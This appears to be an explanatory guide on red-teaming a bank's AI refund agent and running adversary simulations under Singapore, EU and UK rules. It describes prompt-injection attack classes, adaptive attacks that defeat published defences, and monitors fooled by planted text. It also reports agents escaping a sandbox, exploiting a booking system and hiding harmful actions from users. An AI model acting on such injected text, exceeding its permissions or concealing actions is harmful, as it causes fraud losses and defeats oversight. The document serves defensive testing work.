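An agent under attack may do things that nobody planned. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions, use short-lived credentials and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards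 to contain an agent. The guidance is mainly for tests of a model's hacking abilities, which are riskier than a test of a refund agent, but the copy of the dispute agent should still have no route to the real payment system.

### How much to tell the testers

Black-box testers would file claims as ordinary cardholders and see only the agent's replies. Grey-box testers would also have the agent's standing instructions, its list of tools and a description of each filter and check.

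In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing the design of a defence called MELON helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, MELON attributes them to text planted in the data. An automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowledge of this design and 95 per cent with it. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence.

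Giving testers inside information makes sense for a bank that pays them by the day. A gang can spend months learning by trial and error that refunds need a matching duplicate charge, whereas testers with ten days would spend five of them learning the same thing. A short black-box test is still useful for judging likelihood, because it shows how far an outsider gets without help. If only the grey-box testers succeed, the flaw is real but fewer people could exploit it today.

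### Conventional tests

Testers should start with the software and access rights around the model, because an attacker who can send refund orders directly to the payment system doesn't need to inject a prompt.

The testers scan the servers for known flaws and open ports, and search the code for access keys. They log in as one customer and try to open another's receipts. They upload damaged and oversized images to the software that reads receipts. This is a form of fuzzing, which MAS describes in an annex to the TRM Guidelines as feeding a system random data to expose coding errors. The testers try every function that the agent's login allows, and confirm that the permission to change addresses is gone.

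One attempt is usually enough for each of these tests. If the payment system accepts one order from outside the approved servers, it will accept the next one too.

### Attacks on the model and what counts as success

These are the main classes of attack on the dispute agent's model, each with a result that somebody can check afterwards:

| Attack class | What the testers do | What counts as success |
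|---|---|---|
| Imitated authority | Make text in a receipt look like the bank's instructions or the model's own reasoning | A refund order without a matching duplicate charge |
| False prerequisite | Present a harmful action as a routine step in handling the claim | Any tool call that the claim did not need |
| Poisoned document | Change a rule in a copy of the policy folder | A refund that the real rule excludes |
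| Data extraction | Write as customer A and seek customer B's records | Any of B's details in a reply or tool call |
| Misleading summary | Aim text in a large false claim at the agent's summary | An employee approves the claim |
| Overload | Send very long or repetitive inputs | A cost per claim above an agreed limit |

For the first class, testers need to count both how often the model orders a bad refund and how often the money goes out. If the model orders bad refunds in 3 per cent of attempts and the duplicate-charge check blocks them all, the bank has lost nothing, but it now knows that the check is its only protection. A report that gave only the second count would not show this, and somebody might later remove the check to speed up payments.

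Testers also have to look at how the agent reached its result. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, included this in its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems, released on 14 October 2026. According to Chee, testers using the kit check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it kept to its permissions and whether the safeguards worked. IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent had obtained a place would have missed this. Likewise, the dispute agent fails if it correctly refunds a double charge but opens a stranger's account while doing so.

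AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps in IMDA's kit: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continuous monitoring with retesting. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, and added case studies. It also announced the first accredited AI testing firms. IMDA doesn't supervise banks and describes the kit as a starting point. A bank can use it to plan a test and read the logs, but still needs testers who can think like attackers.

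The fraud-scoring model needs a different kind of test because it normally gives the same score to the same payment, so repeating an attempt adds nothing. The testers might take 500 past fraudulent payments that the model blocks, change only the details that a gang controls, and count how many get through. A payment should count as a success only if it meets a minimum value, because a thief who has to cut a S$900 purchase to S$9 to get it approved has gained very little.

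### Turning attempts into a rate

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, but testers differ in what they count as an attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. It reports an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent because the organisers divided by user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. A bank comparing two test reports should check that both use the same denominator.

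Suppose the testers make 300 attempts on the dispute agent and none succeeds. The true success rate might still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of about 1 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate. For other numbers of attempts, the rule of three approximates the bound as 3 divided by the number of attempts.

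A success rate of 1 per cent per attempt is unsafe because an attacker can try many times. With 100 independent tries, an attacker would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The gang that files 200 claims would have an 87 per cent chance. To bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need 3,000 attempts without a success, and even then the gang's chance could be as high as 18 per cent.

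A success rate estimated from only a few successful attacks is also imprecise. With three successes in 300 attempts, the best estimate is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. If attacks on a second model succeeded six times in 300 attempts, a bank shouldn't prefer the first model on that evidence alone.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which the agent version extends, has guidance on what scores are good enough and how much testing different contexts need. For refunds, the bank can calculate a pass mark from the loss it can tolerate. If it can tolerate losing S$1,000 a month to a gang filing 200 claims of S$499, it can accept about two successful claims, a rate of 1 per cent. That calculation holds only if the gang's chance of success does not rise as it files more claims.

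### When attempts are not independent

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect another. Neither is quite true of attacks on a language model.

Testers usually repeat each wording several times. Suppose the 300 failed attempts came from 30 wordings tried ten times each. If each wording either always works or never works, the repeats add no information, so the testers have in effect made 30 attempts and the upper bound is about 10 per cent. Repeats usually add some information, but less than the same number of new wordings would, so the report should give the number of different wordings as well as the total number of attempts.

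Suppose a larger test of 60 wordings, with 50 attempts each, produces 30 bad refund orders out of 3,000. The overall rate is 1 per cent. But if all 30 came from four wordings, the rate for those four is 30 out of 200, or 15 per cent, and a gang that found one of them would keep using it.

The same clustering appears in *FinVault*, a set of tests for financial agents. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 31 simulated business processes in areas such as lending, insurance and payments, with 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations. They attacked each weakness with eight techniques, making 856 attacks in all, and judged success by what changed in the simulated databases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average failure rate, at 6.7 per cent of attacks, and Qwen3-Max had the highest, at 50 per cent.

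Yang and colleagues also found that at least one of the eight techniques could exploit 26 per cent of the weaknesses in tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. If each technique had succeeded independently at the model's overall rate of 6.7 per cent per attack, about 43 per cent would have been exploitable. The successes were therefore concentrated in a smaller set of weaknesses, where roughly one attack in four succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher success rate per attack, 7.4 per cent, but a smaller share of exploitable weaknesses, 21 per cent, so the ranking of the two models depends on the measure. A bank should care more about the share of exploitable weaknesses, since an attacker needs only one and can return to it.

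### Large public competitions

In two competitions run by the testing company Gray Swan AI, many people attacked the same agents and learned as they went. The first, in March and April 2025, offered US$171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and every model violated its policies in every setting at least once. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, while indirect attacks, hidden in data that the agent read, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks that aimed to make the agent take a forbidden action succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time. The dispute agent is exposed to such attacks because it reads receipts and can pay refunds.

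The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one query per target behaviour, the models broke their rules for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. With ten queries, this rose to nearly 100 per cent for most models. A tester who stopped after one query would have recorded a pass for many behaviours that failed within ten.

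*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which used only indirect attacks. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

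The lower rates don't prove that agents became safer between the two competitions, because the settings, models and definitions of success differed. Of these differences, the requirement to hide the attack matters most to a bank. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and only about half of those met the other criteria. A false refund costs the bank S$499 whether or not the agent's reply reveals it, so the rate of harmful actions is the one to use for the dispute agent.

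Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and they saw no levelling off even for the most resistant models. A bank that gets two findings from a ten-day test would probably have got about four from twenty days. Because the number of findings partly depends on the budget, the test report should give the hours and attempts behind it.

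A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. All 63 examples of one family of nearly identical attacks came from one person. These attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and they worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. Two competent testers might never think of such an attack. This is a reason to change testers from year to year, or to run a bug bounty on a copy of the agent.

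When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, many failed, but at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again. If every claim had a 1 per cent chance of success, a gang filing 200 claims with the dispute agent would expect two refunds, worth S$998. If it instead found a receipt that worked on its hundredth claim and reused it with a 50 per cent success rate, it would expect about 50 more refunds, worth S$24,950. The monthly limit on refunds to each account would stop only some of these payments.

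Unlike a fraudster, the attackers in this competition could see the whole conversation before their text entered it and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the competition's rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The dispute agent's rate could be higher, because a customer can reply to the agent's emails and try again with what she has learned. The makers of these models have also released newer ones, so a bank should use the competition only for the general pattern and measure its own rate.

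### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Suppliers often sell filters and special prompts as protection against injection, and cite test results as support. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 such defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the original reports. They used automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed wordings, scored the model's responses and altered the most promising versions. These attacks succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

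Two of the defences relied on prompts. One marked the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted data. A standard list of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against them, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. It also got past four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, succeeding over 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

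*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result from 2025, when Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight of the injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent. If a supplier reports that only 1 per cent of the attacks on a public list got past the dispute agent's filter, the bank has learned only how the filter handles attacks that its designers could have read beforehand.

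Human attackers are still worth paying for. In a 2025 comparison on a selection of cases, one automated search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while hundreds of human participants collectively succeeded every time. This doesn't show that a single consultant would beat today's automated tools. A bank can use both, with people devising attacks and software trying thousands of variations on them. AI-run tests are improving quickly and affect how often a bank can afford to test.

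Filters in ordinary program code that check each reply before delivery have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine arrangements of defences against an automated attacker, which adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only the filter held, letting no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

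This is stronger evidence than 15,000 attempts from a fixed list would be, because the attacker could learn. But the test used one automated attacker, and its targets were a few secrets planted in advance. Code that recognises any customer's transactions in any wording is harder to write than code that recognises those secrets. Refunds are an easier case, since the bank's duplicate-charge check also runs outside the model and only has to compare an order with the card records. The testers should therefore spend at least as much effort on that check as on the model's resistance to manipulative text.

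### Mistakes by automated graders

Testers often have another language model grade the replies, because 3,000 are too many to read carefully by hand. The grader's mistakes distort the measured attack success rate, especially when few attacks actually succeed.

Suppose 1,000 attempts to extract customer data include ten real successes, a rate of 1 per cent. The grader correctly flags 80 per cent of the successes but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the failures. It will therefore flag about eight real successes and 20 false ones, and the reported rate will be 2.8 per cent. Testers who know both error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by 0.78, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This gives the true rate of 1 per cent.

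Missed successes are more dangerous. If the same grader flagged nothing in 300 attempts, the upper bound would be 1.25 per cent, because those attempts are only as informative as 240 graded without misses. Testers can read every flagged reply, but checking the unflagged ones is harder. If they read 300 unflagged replies and find no missed success, up to 1 per cent of the rest could still be misses, which is as large as the rate they were trying to measure.

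Nasr and colleagues warn that graders of this kind are models themselves, so an attack can also cause them to make errors. A program that searches for high scores may find text that the grader scores highly but that does no harm, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary code to check whether an agent had taken the harmful action and used a model only to score the agent's final reply.

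A bank can avoid most of the problem by defining a successful attack as one that leaves a record, such as a refund order in the dummy ledger. For data leaks, the testers can give each invented customer a unique transaction reference and search all replies and tool calls for it. The search will miss replies that paraphrase or encode the data, so people should still read a sample of them all.

### Benchmarks built for finance

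Most published safety benchmarks for finance test whether a model will help someone commit a financial crime. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (2025) includes one, FinRisk-Bench, which has 240 harmful finance questions from five general collections and 42 malicious questions that a model generated from ordinary ones on banks' help pages. Three experts in financial regulation checked the generated questions for realism. The benchmark covers tax evasion, money laundering, insider trading, market manipulation, evasion of regulation and fraud. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) and *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) also use prompts about financial misconduct.

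These benchmarks suit a chatbot that answers customers' questions about tax or investments. The bank would learn little from them about the dispute agent, which could refuse every request for advice on money laundering and still pay a false refund. FinVault is closer to the agent's work. In its payment and settlement tests, the ten models failed against 6.2 to 41.1 per cent of attacks. Yang and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance, though, so an attacker who adapts would probably do better.

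FinVault also includes 107 harmless requests to measure how often a defence blocks legitimate business. Banks should include such requests in their own tests. If a filter wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the dispute agent's 6,000 valid monthly claims, it would inconvenience 120 customers, and the head of card operations might switch it off.

### Severity, repair and retest

MAS expects firms to classify each finding by severity, set a time for repairing each class and assess the risk of any exception. It leaves the number of days to the firm. Here are some possible findings from the test of the dispute agent:

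| Finding | Evidence | Severity | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system refunds the same duplicate charge twice | 2 bad refunds paid in 3,000 attempts; works every time once known | High | 7 days |
| Employees trust false summaries | 8 of 10 false claims approved | High | 30 days |
| Receipt text makes the model order refunds | 30 bad orders in 3,000, all from 4 of 60 wordings; 28 blocked | Medium | 30 days |
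| Damaged image crashes the receipt reader | Every attempt; restarts by itself | Low | 90 days |

The first finding has the lowest success rate in the table and the highest priority. Any cardholder could exploit it, a successful attack yields cash, and no other control would stop it. Severity should depend on what the attacker gains, how much access the attack takes and whether it can be repeated. A low success rate is a weak reason for a low severity rating when the attacker can try again just by sending another email.

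The bank can fix the first finding with a few lines of code that mark a charge as refunded. The injection finding is harder to fix, because a fraudster would get around a block on the four successful wordings by writing a new one. Stronger standing instructions are easy to add and may reduce the rate, but Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without such instructions. Since the bank can't expect to remove the weakness from the model, it should make the payment system reject bad orders, and record the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted it.

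A retest has to be large enough to show that the repair worked. If an attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time before the repair, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 new attempts would all fail even if the repair had done nothing. The testers need about 150 failures in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen below 2 per cent. They should also spend part of the retest attacking the repair itself, and file some honest claims to check that the repair doesn't block them.

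### When a change calls for another test

MAS expects regression testing after any change to a system, to confirm that it still works properly. For the dispute agent, a regression test might consist of 200 honest claims with known answers. A new model could handle all of them correctly yet still be easier to attack than the old one.

Dziemian and colleagues tried the same 2,679 successful attacks on a range of models to measure how far results can change between versions. Of these attacks, 45 per cent worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Settings may matter too, as 30 per cent worked against Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode on and 35 per cent with it off. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success rate was weak and could have been due to chance.

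A bank can quickly replay its saved attacks on each new model, and a success is a clear warning. A clean result is much less informative, because attacks designed for an old model can easily fail against a new one that has other weaknesses. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models in the competition, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, yet people who attacked Opus 4.5 directly succeeded.

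The bank could therefore require a full test, with testers who adapt their attacks, before it introduces a new model version, tool or data source. After a smaller change, such as new wording in the standing instructions or a different filter setting, it could replay the saved attacks and give one tester a day to find new ones. If that tester gets the system to produce a bad refund order, the bank would then run the full test.

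Sometimes the supplier will replace the model before the bank can test the new one. The bank can then route every refund to staff until the test is finished, or lower the agent's limit. Lowering the limit from S$500 to S$50 would cut the bank's loss on each successful false claim to a tenth, and many honest claims would still go through without delay.

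## Simulating a real attacker against live systems

The penetration test of the card-dispute agent measured how often a doctored receipt led to a bad refund. It could not show whether the bank would notice a real theft, because the staff on duty knew about the test and could blame any odd alert on the testers. In an adversary simulation, the defenders don't know the attack is an exercise, and the bank learns as much from their response as from the attack.

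### What a penetration test leaves out

The attackers in a simulation pursue a real criminal's goal, such as stealing money, and choose their own route to it, rather than looking for as many weaknesses as possible. Under ABS's *Red Team* (2024), the Singapore bankers' guidelines on these exercises, they may also deceive staff and try to get into buildings.

A penetration test of the agent does not test how staff decide whether an attack is under way and what to do about it. Suppose that at 6 pm on a Friday the payment system rejects four refund orders in a row because they fail the duplicate-charge check. An analyst has to decide whether this is a software fault or an attack. If it looks like an attack, somebody has to decide whether to switch off the refund tool and leave honest customers waiting until Monday. The analyst may not know who has that authority, and the head of card operations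 may not answer the phone.

A simulation is more limited than a real attack. ABS points out that the testers usually have a deadline, obey the law and may not threaten or coerce anyone. If they fail, criminals with more time and fewer restraints might still succeed.

### How an exercise runs in Singapore

In the TRM Guidelines, MAS expects firms to hold two kinds of exercise. In the first (section 13.3), staff regularly practise responding to an attack, recovering from it and communicating about it. They may talk through an invented incident, work on a simulated network or face attempts to trick them. The second (section 13.4) is an adversarial attack simulation exercise, which tests a firm's defences and response plan against prevalent threats. Both were new in the 2021 edition, according to Kroll's *Demystifying the MAS’ 2021 Technology Risk Management Guidelines*.

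MAS sets no frequency for the simulation. ABS recommends running one at least every 24 months, or every 12 if the firm thinks it necessary. ABS warns firms not to rely on its guidelines alone for compliance, although MAS belonged to the working group behind them.

A small group runs the exercise under a code name. Its head, the exercise director, decides at every stage whether the attackers may continue. The group also includes a few people from areas such as risk, legal and incident management. Some of them should be people who normally receive escalated incidents, so that they can stop a false alarm before it reaches the police.

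The group begins with threat intelligence. General intelligence covers attacks on other banks or in the same region, while targeted intelligence covers the criminals most likely to attack this bank, and their aims and methods. Section 13.5 of the TRM Guidelines calls for scenarios that are challenging but plausible. ABS advises setting the attackers' entry point and final goal, and letting them choose how to get from one to the other. In one of its examples, the attackers trick privileged users into giving them a foothold, look for the servers that handle SWIFT interbank payments and try to transfer $100,000.

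The attack takes place on live systems because a copy has no real staff defending it. If the last step is too dangerous, the attackers can gain access to the live payment system and then make the fraudulent payment on a replica with the same level of access. The group can also rule out some systems, and the final report should list them with the reasons.

Attackers who get stuck may receive help, which ABS calls a concession. The director might give them a laptop or a staff account. The final report must list every concession, because each one changes what the result means. If the director supplied a password, the exercise shows what a thief with that password could do, but not how easily a thief could get it.

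The director can divert, pause or end the attack at any time. If the attackers find traces of a real intruder, the bank should deal with that intruder immediately, before the exercise continues. If they find a serious flaw in a system open to the internet, they must tell the group at once. The bank may then repair the flaw and give the attackers the access they would have gained through it.

Afterwards the attackers remove their tools and report how they got in, and the defenders can write their own account of what they saw. The two sides may then go through the attack together step by step. When a language model was part of the attack, they should work from saved prompts and outputs, since the receipt that produced a refund in week 10 may be refused during the replay. The bank then assigns an owner and a date to each repair.

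### The European Union's compulsory version

The EU's DORA requires selected institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT) on live systems at least every three years. An authority can make the tests more or less frequent for a particular institution. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* sets out the detailed rules.

The selection depends mainly on size and on how much damage a failure would do to others. It includes:

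- banks that are systemically important globally or nationally, and members of their groups
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years
- electronic money institutions that passed the same threshold, or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding, in each of those years
- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which hold securities and stand between the two sides of trades
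- the largest trading venues and insurers

An authority can release one of these institutions if its risks don't justify a test, and can select others whose risks do.

The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework for intelligence-led tests that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The current edition is the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how to apply it to "significant" banks, for which the ECB is the testing authority. Neither document is binding, and DORA and the Commission's regulation take precedence over both.

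| | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance | Law |
| Who | All financial institutions, in proportion to risk | Institutions selected by an authority |
| How often | At least every 24 months, according to ABS | At least every three years, unless the authority changes it |
| Length | Typically four to six months in all at a large institution | At least 12 weeks for the active attack alone |
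| Scenarios | No fixed number | At least three |
| Attackers | Internal or external | External only for significant banks; external at least every third test for others |
| Threat intelligence | Internal or external | External only |
| Supervisor's part | A firm may want to give notice | Approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan |
| Final document | Report and repair plan | Report, repair plan and attestation |

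An institution needs the authority's approval to use its own staff as attackers. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the institution or its group's IT provider for the past 12 months. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal, so an institution cannot meet the requirement for external testers by adding one consultant to its own team.

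The attestation lets authorities in other EU countries recognise the test. It confirms that the institution followed the rules but doesn't measure how well it resisted the attack, so a bank that lost control of its payment system could still receive one. The ECB says that a breach of secrecy may mean that the conditions for an attestation are not met, so a bank that repelled every attack could be refused one because someone had warned its defenders. A voluntary test doesn't count towards the three-year cycle.

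### What exercises in the United Kingdom found

The UK's programme, CBEST, is older than TIBER-EU. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) marked the programme's tenth anniversary. The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority use CBEST to assess systemically important firms. In 2024 they added a related scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms.

The three regulators publish a yearly review of the findings. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* draws on 13 assessments and appeared on 21 January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). Most of the weaknesses were familiar. Firms had left systems unpatched or badly configured, and had given administrators and service accounts (logins that software uses) more access than they needed. Some had not properly separated development systems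 from live ones. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

Detection was also weak. Some firms had poorly tuned alerts, which made them less able to spot the attack early. Others didn't inspect network traffic well enough to find an attacker hiding in seemingly ordinary activity.

The attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The Bank of England doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The review also reports that firms rated their handling of threat intelligence above their own targets. Those ratings came from questionnaires and don't show that a firm would act on the intelligence in time.

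None of the review's technical findings concerns an attack on a bank's own AI system. The review mentions AI as a technology the financial sector increasingly relies on and as a tool for attackers. The regulators combine the results of all 13 assessments, so one or two may have involved an AI system without the review mentioning it. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience stress test will include threats from frontier AI. The test could assess how firms would cope with those threats without including an attack on a bank's model. For now, a bank that wants to know how well its agents would withstand an attack has to test them itself.

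Hong Kong's equivalent is Intelligence-led Cyber Attack Simulation Testing (iCAST). It is part of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework, which also requires banks to assess their inherent risk and the maturity of their defences. Banks there should check the authority's current text for the required scope and timing, since Singapore's 24 months and the European Union's three years do not apply. A group operating in several places may be able to reuse one exercise if it plans for the strictest rules and includes the systems each supervisor cares about.

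### Three ways for AI to enter the scope

An AI system can be the target, as when attackers try to take money through the card-dispute agent. Whether a test includes the agent depends partly on which functions count as critical. ABS counts a function as critical if its compromise would cause financial loss, which fits the agent well. An EU test covers "critical or important" functions, and a dispute service that staff could run by hand might not qualify. Card payments almost certainly would, and the test could include the agent as part of them.

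In an EU test, at most one of the chosen scenarios may rest on a possible future threat. The others must be based on intelligence about real attackers. Few criminals are known to have attacked banks' AI agents, so a bank might use the one future-threat scenario to test such an attack. It could also base a scenario on a fraud gang known for making false refund claims, and have the testers send similar claims to the agent.

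Attackers can also use an AI system to reach other systems. For example, they might have one junior employee's password and want to get into the payment system. They could search shared folders for days, and might set off an alert by opening hundreds of files. Or they could ask the AI staff assistant how to log in to the payment system's test server. If a colleague has left the server's password in a spreadsheet that the employee is allowed to open, the assistant may find it. The UK review shows that such spreadsheets exist, and an assistant makes them much easier to find.

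The third possibility is that AI is part of the defence, as with the fraud-scoring model. Banks may also use language models to sort security alerts, and the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* covers the design of software that uses such models in cyber defence. An attacker controls some of the text in an alert, such as the subject of an email or the name of a file. The attacker could write in a file name that the security team has already approved the file, hoping that the model will close the alert. If it does, no analyst sees the attack, and the defenders' report will omit an action that the attackers' log records. The exercise director should therefore keep a list of every alert that the model closed.

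This kind of exercise needs people who know how to attack AI models. The European Commission requires an external team to have a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration and red team testing, and two other members with at least two years each. None of that experience has to involve AI, so a bank should ask for examples of the team's work on AI models.

### An exercise on the card-dispute agent

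The bank in Singapore plans a 22-week exercise with three objectives. The attackers should obtain at least S$5,000 in refunds that the bank's rules forbid. They should use the staff assistant to find a way into the folder of refund policies. Finally, they should get an employee to approve a false claim for S$5,000 after the repairs that followed the penetration test.

For each objective, the director records when the attackers first acted, when an alert appeared, when a person began to investigate and when the bank stopped the attack. The working group decides in advance that an investigation should start within one hour and that the refund tool should be switched off within four hours.

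| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The head of security appoints the director, who forms a group of six and chooses a code name |
| 2 | Lawyers obtain permission from the software firm and the model's host; a senior executive signs a letter that the attackers can show if someone catches them |
| 3 | The group arranges 20 test card accounts and a test merchant |
| 4–5 | Analysts study refund gangs and what an outsider can learn about the bank |
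| 6 | The analysts propose scenarios and the director chooses |
| 7 | The attackers write their plan and the director approves it |
| 8 | The attackers file ordinary claims to see how the agent replies |
| 9–10 | They send doctored receipts and false claims |
| 11 | If no bad refund has gone out, the director exempts the test accounts from the duplicate-charge check |
| 12 | They file the S$5,000 claim and telephone the staff who handle it |
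| 13 | They try to obtain an employee's password; if they fail, the director supplies one |
| 14 | They use the staff assistant to look for the policy folder |
| 15 | They file false claims more and more openly until someone reacts |
| 16 | Spare week for delays; the director then tells the defenders |
| 17 | The attackers remove their tools, and the bank reverses the refunds |
| 18–19 | Attackers and defenders write their reports |
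| 20 | Both sides replay the attack from the logs |
| 21 | The bank assigns each repair to an owner |
| 22 | Senior management approves the plan and its deadlines |

An EU version would need a longer attack, because weeks 8 to 16 cover only nine weeks and the minimum is 12. It would also need the authority's approval at several points.

Real customers use the agent throughout, so the exercise needs limits. The attackers may file at most ten claims a day, which adds about 5 per cent to the usual load. They may take at most S$15,000 in total, and the money stays in accounts the bank controls. Using the test merchant means no real shopkeeper has to answer questions about invented purchases.

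Customer data needs more care, since a successful attack could expose real transactions to outsiders. The bank adds a few invented customers to the live records and tells the attackers to ask only for those. If the agent returns a real customer's details, the attackers stop and tell the director. ABS advises showing the working group only a small, redacted sample as proof and, ideally, leaving the check to someone already authorised to see the data. The attackers destroy their copies at the end.

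The policy folder is even more dangerous, because a false rule in the live folder would affect every claim until someone removed it. The attackers may therefore add a rule about the test merchant to prove they can edit the folder, and try anything broader on a copy.

The defenders can cause harm too, because they believe the attack is real. They may switch off the agent, reset hundreds of passwords or wipe computers. A successful response to this attack would include switching off the refund tool, so the director shouldn't prevent that merely to keep the service running. The bank can have three extra people ready to process claims, under some other pretext. If staff are about to wipe a server that other services need, the director should step in, even if that reveals the exercise.

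Suppose the first bad refund goes out at 10 am on a Tuesday. An alert about refunds just under S$500 appears 20 minutes later, but the analyst takes it for a software fault and closes it. A second analyst reopens it on Thursday. Nobody switches off the refund tool until 4 pm on Friday, because the security team thinks only card operations may do so. The bank has taken 78 hours to stop an attack that it detected in 20 minutes. A gang taking ten refunds of S$499 a day would have made about S$16,000 in that time. The bank could fix this by giving the analyst on duty the authority to switch off the tool, because a better model would not have stopped the attack sooner.

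### Whether a rare exercise is worth its cost

An EU institution has up to six months from notification to submit the scope of its test. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks, and the attack at least 12. The replay may come ten weeks after that, and the repair plan another eight weeks after the authority has accepted the reports. An institution that used all of this time would need about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals. The attack would end about 18 weeks before the institution finished its repair plan. If the supplier replaced the model every month, the last version the testers attacked would be about four versions out of date by then, and the first about seven.

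The three-year gap between tests makes this worse. A fraud model that the bank retrains monthly will go through 36 versions between tests. ABS describes a milder form of the problem, in which a planned attack can fail at the last minute because the bank has patched a server. UK regulators also warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

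The objection is right about the model. Last year's exercise is very weak evidence that the current version resists injection, and a bank should get that evidence from the cheaper tests it runs when the model changes. But most of the UK findings had nothing to do with the version of any model. A helpdesk that doesn't check callers, a service account with too much access, a badly tuned alert and confusion about who may switch off a refund tool can all persist through many software updates. Also, only an attack that staff believe is real will show how they behave when they think they are under attack.

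A bank can therefore learn more from an exercise if the attackers spend less time trying to trick the model. If penetration testers have already shown that some wordings get the model to approve a bad refund, the director can grant the attackers one in the first week instead of the eleventh. The attackers would then have more time to test whether anyone at the bank traces the money.

One exercise still tests the response only once, and a different analyst on another day might have recognised the attack immediately. The bank can collect more evidence with small unannounced drills, which fit MAS's request for regular exercises. Once a quarter, the director could plant one forbidden refund order and time the reaction, which over two years would give eight timings from different shifts at little cost. The bank would still need the full exercise, because the drills wouldn't test the whole route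 from a stranger's email to a theft, and staff who came to expect them might react faster than they would to a real attack.

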